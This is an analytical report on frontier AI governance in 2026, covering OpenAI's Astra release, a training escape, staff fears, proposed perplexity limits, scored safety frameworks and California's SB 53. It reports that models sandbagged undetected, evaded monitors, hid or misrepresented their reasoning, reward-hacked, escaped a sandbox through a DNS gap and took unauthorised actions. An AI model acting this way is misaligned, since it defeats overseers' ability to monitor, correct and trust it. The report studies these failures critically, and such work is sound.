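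Astra may also have detected that it was being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. Such awareness is a common reason to distrust good results, but it could also make bad results look worse, because a model may be more likely to attack a world it has identified as simulated, where an attack would do no real harm. It therefore weakens both OpenAI's evidence and AISI's.

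AISI published its full findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. The system card already had a section on its alignment tests, so OpenAI had not kept the work secret. But customers and independent researchers would have had a better chance to question the decision if AISI had published the full findings before the launch.

On Astra's abilities, by contrast, later outside testing supports OpenAI's judgement. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI describes its hardest exercise of this kind to date, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Astra solved it with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI had a commercial reason to rate Astra lower, so it probably wasn't exaggerating for safety's sake when it called the model Critical.

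### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI guarded against misbehaviour partly with monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said on launch day that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

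Testers had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so these results don't show that it would do so without being told to. OpenAI also argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. Both points are fair, but monitors are most useful when a model misbehaves. If a model becomes better behaved but harder to monitor, the safety case depends more on tests of its behaviour, and AISI and OpenAI had got opposite results from those tests.

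In November OpenAI found that Astra had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). Nobody had told Astra to hide its behavior in this case. The discovery shows that the company's warning on launch day described a practical weakness in its safeguards, but it came two months after the release, so it can't show that OpenAI ignored the problem in September.

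### Did the framework delay Astra, or did OpenAI meet its own deadline?

There is a good case that the framework worked. OpenAI had named the danger years before any of its models came close to it. It announced its suspicion within a day of forming it, before it had finished testing, and then devoted substantial resources to safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company also moved staff to security and safety, and accepted "great cost and delays to frontier research".

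OpenAI was also slowing down while others continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. This claim was convenient for a competitor. It was also questionable, because AISI had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI may therefore have borne the disadvantage of a precaution that Anthropic needed at least as much.

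The monitoring bill is better evidence of OpenAI's concern than its announcements are, because it is a more costly signal. OpenAI must keep paying it for as long as people use Astra with tools, and the extra checks may also annoy customers by interrupting legitimate work. How much the delay hurt OpenAI is harder to judge. The four weeks are counted from OpenAI's warning about an "upcoming" model, not from a planned launch date. If OpenAI had always meant to launch in early September, it lost few sales to the delay, although the pause still slowed its research.

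The timetable can also be read less favorably. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Sixteen days later, it released Astra under that framework. The company had not simply ignored its own warning, because the safeguards went beyond the framework's text. But it had not yet finished the rules that outsiders could use to judge whether those safeguards were enough.

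In a single post on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, declared its safeguards sufficient and announced a release "soon". People outside the company had no time to challenge the evidence between the rating and the decision to release. The two days before the release were too short for independent researchers to examine the evidence properly, and they did not get the system card until the release began.

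TNW counts the August slowdown in OpenAI's favour, however one views the company's decision to split up its Preparedness team. That seems right, since a company indifferent to the framework would be unlikely to have held back its largest training run. OpenAI's later delay of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that the company could at least decide against a launch.

Neither delay shows that the bar was high enough. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to slow down and probably led to better safeguards, but it did not specify how long the delay should last or what evidence should end it. OpenAI's executives decided both while a flagship product was waiting. They may have chosen the right date, but they could have used the same phrase to defend a release two weeks earlier or two months later. OpenAI had not finished securing its research systems, since it paused training again on 20 September, 17 days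 after the release began.

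## Staff debate whether the next models should be released at all

On 20 September 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, one of the company's research models reached the public internet during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. At that point it was deciding whether to keep building the model, long before any launch. By November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether to release their next models at all.

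### Eleven days in September

The model was practising web search on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live one. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use, and reached a public chatbot.

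In its safety case for training, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false. This supports writing safety cases, because staff have a definite reason to stop when a written assumption fails. In June, before the Hugging Face breach, on-call staff had let a test continue because they saw no need to interrupt it. It is less reassuring that the model found the gap before OpenAI's testers did.

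OpenAI also said beforehand what would end the pause, which it had not done when it delayed Astra in August. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have people try again to break the system, but OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough.

The length of the pause is slightly uncertain. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt development on 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. If that is right, the original run stopped for eleven days, but much of the other work for only about six. Condon also reports that when OpenAI announced the pause, it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It restarted training in offline environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet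 blocked* (2026).

### Two reviews before a release

During the pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training. It called such cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties any such argument to "a given context". The context matters because a model that is safe in a sealed training environment may not be safe on an engineer's computer with access to the company's code.

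OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review mainly covers what the model might do by itself once it leaves isolation, and the second also covers what millions of outside users might do with it.

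OpenAI's 2025 framework already required safeguards before wide internal use of some models. A review at each step is simpler and harder to forget. It also makes it easier to keep a model inside the company when it passes the first review but fails the second.

Outsiders have begun to take part, though in a limited way. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four groups for a pilot:

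| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings show about its training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

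Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site for Transluce staff. If Apollo's team started when Apollo announced the pilot, it will finish in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI could easily launch another model before then.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a test,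 Apollo would have to find the records or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing the claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal.

These are better terms than outside testers usually got in 2025, when some had only days to test a nearly finished model. They still give testers much less access than employees have, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the pilot clearly did not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

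### What employees told Axios

On 24 November the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said these models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

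The sources gave two main reasons. First, a more capable model gets better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety measures. Second, they said the most advanced models sometimes hid their written reasoning or wrote a misleading version for whoever was checking. One researcher said that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

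*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced a plan to do any of these.

Two dozen is a lot of sources for a story like this, and public events support part of what they said. A model had escaped its restrictions in September, and OpenAI had admitted on launch day that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The word "many" is much harder to check. Both companies employ thousands of people, and Axios did not survey them. Some of its sources were outside the companies. Readers don't know how the rest divided between OpenAI and Anthropic, how senior they were, how many had worked with these models, or how many wanted to stop training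 and how many only wanted a delay. Employees who think their company is handling the problem well also have less reason to talk to a reporter.

The report is therefore good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but not of which side had more support. Some insiders told Axios they thought the problem could be fixed.

### What people would sign

Several people had already said similar things under their own names. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had once defended its policy as a kind of pause, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Later that month Hubinger wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too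 fast for us to keep safe". A signed statement like this is better evidence of what senior safety staff think than an anonymous one, because Hubinger still works at Anthropic and had something to lose by making it.

Hubinger was quoting an essay by Dario Amodei about pacing the frontier. In September Amodei called for an "intentional global slowdown", with the support of Altman and of Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, according to *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call* (Chen, 2026). Employees of both companies attached statements to a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In one, Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety".

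On 9 September OpenAI promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits on development in an essay, "Perplexity and intelligence". On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

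These statements sound alike, but they would commit their authors to quite different things:

| Statement | What it would oblige its author to do |
|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Nothing, since it is a warning |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown | A call for a global slowdown does not oblige Anthropic to slow down alone |
| The "Pacing the Frontier" letter | A signature supports the request, but does not oblige an employee to stop work on new models |
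| OpenAI's promise of 9 September | Work with other labs and argue for common rules, whether or not anyone agrees |
| "Perplexity and intelligence" | Stay within a limit until monitoring reaches a milestone, once developers have agreed on both |
| Altman and Brockman's essay | Show adequate safeguards at each threshold, once developers have set the thresholds |

Pachocki's proposal comes closest to a rule that could stop a company, because it would define the stopping point with a number. It is also the easiest to test for flaws.

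### A limit based on prediction

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) after the first stage of training. Developers usually report its logarithm, and lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, measured on company code that OpenAI had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

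Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%. He does not know what they will be and thinks labs may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to keep getting worse. Developers would therefore agree not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the model's written reasoning.

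A general measure of prediction has an advantage over the capability thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks, because it might help a lab anticipate unfamiliar abilities. A test for hacking or weapons can only detect a danger that somebody has thought of.

Labs don't measure loss per token in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, and smaller pieces are easier to predict. Suppose two models each give the correct word a one-in-eight chance. If one lab splits the word into two tokens and the other splits it into three, the first model's loss is 1.04 per token and the second's is 0.69. The second model appears to have entered Pachocki's danger zone, although both models predict the word equally well.

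Labs could correct for this by scoring each character of a shared text. They would then have to keep that text out of everyone's training data, which is difficult but probably not impossible.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. He pointed out that each lab also tests on its own code. His more serious objection was that if labs limit only the first stage of training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored about 0.904 for prediction, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The difference came entirely from later training, so a limit on prediction alone would have treated the two models as equal.

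Pachocki had partly allowed for this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". But developers would have to agree on each added measurement, and the proposal would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive. Altman and Brockman left the exact threshold open. Neither their essay nor Pachocki's named an outside body to check the scores, whereas Kaplan suggested evaluators working inside the labs.

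### Would keeping the models inside help?

Keeping a model for internal use only is the least painful of the three options for a lab, which could keep training and still benefit from its best model. It does solve one problem, because people without access can't trick the model into helping with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the company no longer needs classifiers good enough to withstand millions of users.

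Withholding a release does much less about a model that misbehaves without anyone asking it to. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and the September escape happened during training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the danger may be even greater inside the lab, where staff give a model access to code, computers and the training of its successors. A misaligned model could secretly run copies of itself on the company's machines or corrupt the data used to train the next one. Tests on the finished model, shortly before release, would come too late. The UK institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*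 (2026) similarly says that risks are now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself".

Anthropic already has a model that it keeps for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company called it one of many exploratory versions, so it may have had reasons other than danger for not releasing it. Outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic described it in its August Risk Report. When a company doesn't release a model, it also loses most of the outsiders who would have found the model's faults after a launch.

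If the strongest models stay inside two or three firms and speed up those firms' research, as Anthropic told investors it expected, everyone else will fall further behind with each generation. In August, Zuckerberg had called this the most dangerous scenario of all. Meta had a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry doesn't depend on Meta's motives. Doctors and scientists would be unable to use the best systems, and governments would have to rely on the companies to tell them what those systems could do.

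Narrower products would reduce this loss. A company could run a powerful model on a customer's chemistry or mathematics problem and hand over only the answer, which gives a would-be attacker much less useful information. But the model would still run on the company's computers, so it might still act against its developers. Of the three options, only stopping the training of stronger models would prevent new risks of that kind. It would also mean giving up the most, and if one company stopped alone, its rivals would continue.

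### Fixable, or only profitable?

How long a lab should hold back a model depends on whether the problem can be fixed, as some staff think. If it can, the lab should delay the release until it has the fix, and keeping the model internal permanently would waste a useful model. Pachocki's proposal fits this view, because developers could go past his limit once they had better monitoring. The researcher who expected to be tricked would answer that a lab might not be able to tell whether a fix had worked, since a model smart enough to need it could also be smart enough to pass the tests even if the fix had failed. Monitoring that did not depend on the model's cooperation would settle much of this disagreement, but in November both sides were still guessing whether anyone would develop it in time.

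Employees who knew what releasing these models would involve told Mills they feared executives would put profit first. Some thought executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. The signed accounts suggest instead that leaders recognized the risks. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened it for the press. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

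Better information might change executives' decisions if they don't understand the danger. But if Coxon and Marks are right that executives understand it and go ahead anyway, another internal warning will make little difference. An agreement between the labs would help more, because it would remove the fear of being overtaken.

The companies can point to some decisions that cost them money. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. But pausing for days or weeks costs much less than giving up a product. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how both companies had been preparing to sell shares to the public.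 Investors who buy those shares expect the companies to sell their best models. Anthropic's spokesperson promised only that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

The US government seemed unlikely to decide the matter for them. In September, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Condon reported that President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to share information on the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

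## How firmly the published documents bind the companies

Because the US federal government is unwilling to slow releases, restraint depends mostly on the companies' own documents and on a few state and European laws. Judging how firm such documents are in general requires evidence from more than one company's conduct in one launch, and two groups of researchers have compared many companies. One group scored the promises in the companies' safety frameworks, and the other checked whether the companies had kept their 2023 pledges to the White House.

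### What twelve frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, and took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

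Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high. A company that copied the best passage any rival had written on each point would still score only 54%.

Most of the frameworks leave a pause to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". The researchers also asked whether each company had a clear policy of stopping if its safeguards fell short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026, when it withdrew most of its promise to pause.

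Executives usually make the final decision on whether to approve a model, including at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ten of the twelve companies described their approval procedure reasonably well, scoring at least 50%. An outsider can therefore often find out who will decide, but not which result would lead them to withhold approval. No company set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

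The companies can be more precise about containment (protecting a model from theft or escape) than about deployment safeguards, which prevent misuse by users. The best score was 74% for containment and 40% for deployment. But the 74% went to Amazon, which filled nearly three pages with details such as its encryption standards. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40% on both, so the leading labs had made little use of the established security practices they could have borrowed.

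The study scores documents, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Still, the researchers published a quotation and a reason for every score, so readers can check the scores. They also compared different versions of the documents. In 2025 Google DeepMind changed a promise that safety cases "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three review councils with "appropriate governance function". The researchers found no clear justification for such changes.

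### Did the companies keep their White House pledges?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no tests for 16 companies. A company earned a point only if its own publications through the end of 2024 showed it had done what the pledge described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, compared with about 50% if both had guessed. All four researchers then settled the disagreements.

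| Pledge | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 92% on average, or 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Sharing information on risks | About 53% on average; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with government |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average, with eight companies at zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |
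| Red-teaming | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the pledge lists |
| Public reporting | Every company reported capabilities, but OpenAI earned no point for reporting limitations |
| Research on risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |

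The paper also gives 22.9% for protecting weights, but that doesn't match its scores for individual companies. A low score here may mean that a company kept its security measures private, since only the pledge on public reporting required publication.

Some of the tests were easy to pass. Google, for example, earned a point for empowering its safety teams partly because it built safety assessments into its launch preparations. It had such assessments for Bard too, but launched Bard over its reviewers' objections.

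The five companies did much better on the pledges than on the frameworks:

| Company | Framework score | White House score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Median of all companies studied | 18% | 50% |

The two columns measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the companies behave better than they promise. The pledges were vague, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that conflicted with them. The scores also can't show that the pledges changed anything, because a company might have red-teamed its models without a pledge.

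### Five questions for a promise

A reader can test how firmly any promise about deployment binds a company by asking what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, what the company must then do, who can waive the promise, and who outside the company would know whether it was kept.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promises that if a model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, it will hold the model back until it has added safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". How firmly this binds OpenAI depends on what counts as acceptable, which the framework does not define with a number. It sorts models into three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but does not specify a tier at which the risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI makes that judgement itself, based on "the totality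 of available evidence", with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and sometimes from outside experts.

No clause lets anyone waive this rule, but OpenAI can rewrite the document. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives important changes "for oversight", which is weaker than being asked for approval, and OpenAI may publish them up to 30 days after they take effect. Outsiders would learn the company's reasoning mainly from the system card, when the model is already on sale.

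Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a promise in its July 2026 policy to delay a highly capable model when the company is clearly ahead of its competitors. Google DeepMind's is a 2025 promise about safety cases, and the company has since revised its framework.

| | OpenAI (2026) | Anthropic (2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Residual risk above "acceptable" levels | A highly capable model, now or very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A model with critical capabilities |
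| Who judges? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, through a corporate governance body |
| What must happen? | No deployment until new safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A delay until Anthropic can strongly argue that it has contained the risk, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead | The body must approve a safety case before general availability |
| Who may waive it? | Nobody, but OpenAI can change the document | Nobody, but Anthropic can decide that its lead has gone, or its board can amend the policy | Nobody named, but Google decides which releases count as generally available |
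| Who outside would know? | Readers of the system card, at launch | Readers of the next Risk Report, and in some cases an outside reviewer | Possibly a government, which Google "aims" to inform of a material risk to public safety |

Each of the three companies judges whether its own promise applies, and none needs an outsider's permission to release a model. A lab could make a firmer promise by committing not to release a model if a named outside tester got past its safeguards in more than 1% of attempts, and to let the tester publish the result within a week. Everybody could then see whether the lab had kept its promise, even if it had chosen a bad test or the wrong percentage.

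### When each lab waits for the other

Competitor clauses add a further difficulty, because what one lab must do depends on what another lab does. Suppose two labs, A and B, have models that are ready to sell but would be safer after three more months of work. Each lab scores the possible outcomes out of ten, counting both safety and profit:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
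| A releases | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B waits, A prefers to wait, because 10 points is better than 8. If B releases, A prefers to release, because 6 is better than 2. The same is true for B. Both do best if both wait, but each has to guess what the other will do. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will wait, waiting is worth 6.8 points on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2) and releasing is worth 7.2. With these numbers, A waits only if it thinks the chance that B will wait is more than two-thirds. Two labs that each put that chance at 60% will both release and get 6 points each, instead of the 10 each would get if both waited.

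The wording of a clause can strengthen or weaken its hold on competing labs. Under OpenAI's clause, a lab keeps its full safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. If two labs followed that rule, neither could relax its safeguards first. Anthropic promises a delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so two labs that followed its rule and knew little about each other's unreleased models would both be free to go ahead.

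Other companies have made comparison with competitors part of how they measure risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed it to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors already offer. In the Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Once a rival's model could enable the same threat, Meta's would not cross the threshold, so Meta would have no lowered safeguard to announce.

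The argument for such clauses is that a lone pause may achieve little. In the example, a lab that waits alone gets only 2 points, and the public is exposed to the other lab's model anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, the large labs' industry association, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

The objection is that the labs' standards can all fall together. Suppose every lab may release a model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. Ten such releases, each measured against the last, could raise the risk by as much as 63% without any lab breaking the rule. OpenAI made the same mistake on a small scale in 2019 when it compared the full GPT-2 with the version it had just released. Measuring against the risk on a fixed date would prevent this drift, but it would also hold a lab responsible for risks that others had created.

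I think the defence justifies only a narrow clause, which would let a lab relax a safeguard that a rival has demonstrably made useless, but not one that it merely suspects a rival might make useless. Better information would also help, since each lab in the example would wait if it were surer of the other. The labs may have worried too much about competition law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they have more room to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

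### What the law can compel

A law could give every lab the same minimum standard and some assurance that its rivals will meet it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The state can therefore enforce a company's own safety policy. Ziosi (2026) reports in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

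The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

| | What it can compel | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published framework that the developer follows, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
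| EU AI Act and code of practice | A framework that meets the code's criteria, and reports on each model's risks | Under Article 101 of the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53's protection for employees | No retaliation against covered employees, and an anonymous reporting channel at large developers | Court orders and the employee's legal fees |

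Penalties can be much larger in Europe than in California. The European maximum would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A $1 million fine in California would be about a millionth of the value of Anthropic, which investors put at $965 billion in 2026. California's attorney general can also seek penalties for false and misleading statements, according to McGuireWoods (2025), and being caught making one could harm a company far more than the fine.

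SB 53 also gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, so the state must rely on the press, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face breach, an omission that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called a mistake (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because OpenAI's models escaped during a test. The law's definition of an incident includes a model that deceptively gets around its developer's controls, but only "outside of testing", as Regulatory Oversight (2025) describes it. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI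 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The first accusations and the first lawsuit

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. Fortune (2026) reported an accusation in February over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In September the group added that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra, although its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes such tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. Only the attorney general can enforce this part of the law, so The Midas Project can't take the matter to court itself.

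The missing tier for cyberattacks matters little, because the framework defines its highest cyber tier in almost the same words as the Critical level that OpenAI publicly gave Astra. The missing rating for loss of control matters more, especially after the July breach, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. But OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". The law can hold OpenAI to its promise, but OpenAI chose wording so qualified that a court might decide it had complied.

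On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. The state wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up profits from the practices the state calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

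The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older, general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances on its title page. It accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its tests were under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. If the state wins on its claim about OpenAI's public assurances, a lab could be liable for a misleading safety promise even when no AI law required it to make one.

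### Employees who report dangers

Employees can make up for some of the missing checks because they may know that a company skipped a test long before an investigator does. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation when they report substantial dangers or breaches of the law to the attorney general or federal regulators. But according to Latham & Watkins, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who heard second-hand about Microsoft's test in India, might well not have qualified.

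Employees who win in court can get an order against the company and their legal fees, but not damages, which is modest protection for someone who might lose a career and valuable shares. Some companies had voluntarily promised more. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for protecting staff who speak up, partly because it promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to block safety concerns. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not rule out retaliation. After the July breach, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect employees who reported harm from retaliation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

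From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of what covered employees report, according to ZwillGen. The summaries could show whether employees use the reporting channel, although a low number of reports might mean either that little is wrong or that staff are afraid to report.

### Do companies promise less when a promise is binding?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law only makes companies follow through on their rules, and that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that fears a lawsuit can therefore protect itself by writing fewer or vaguer rules.

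OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal documents from their more ambitious ones. OpenAI has the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and Stelling and colleagues found it less comprehensive than the company's main policy. The separation may be mostly practical, since the laws have their own definitions and deadlines. It also lets the companies argue that the state cannot enforce their most demanding promises.

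However, the law has widened the range of dangers OpenAI promises to consider. OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control and manipulation, and sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, but its promises are more loosely worded.

Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but the timing is only limited evidence that the law prompted the withdrawal. The company gave other reasons at length, and it already had a separate document for its legal duties.

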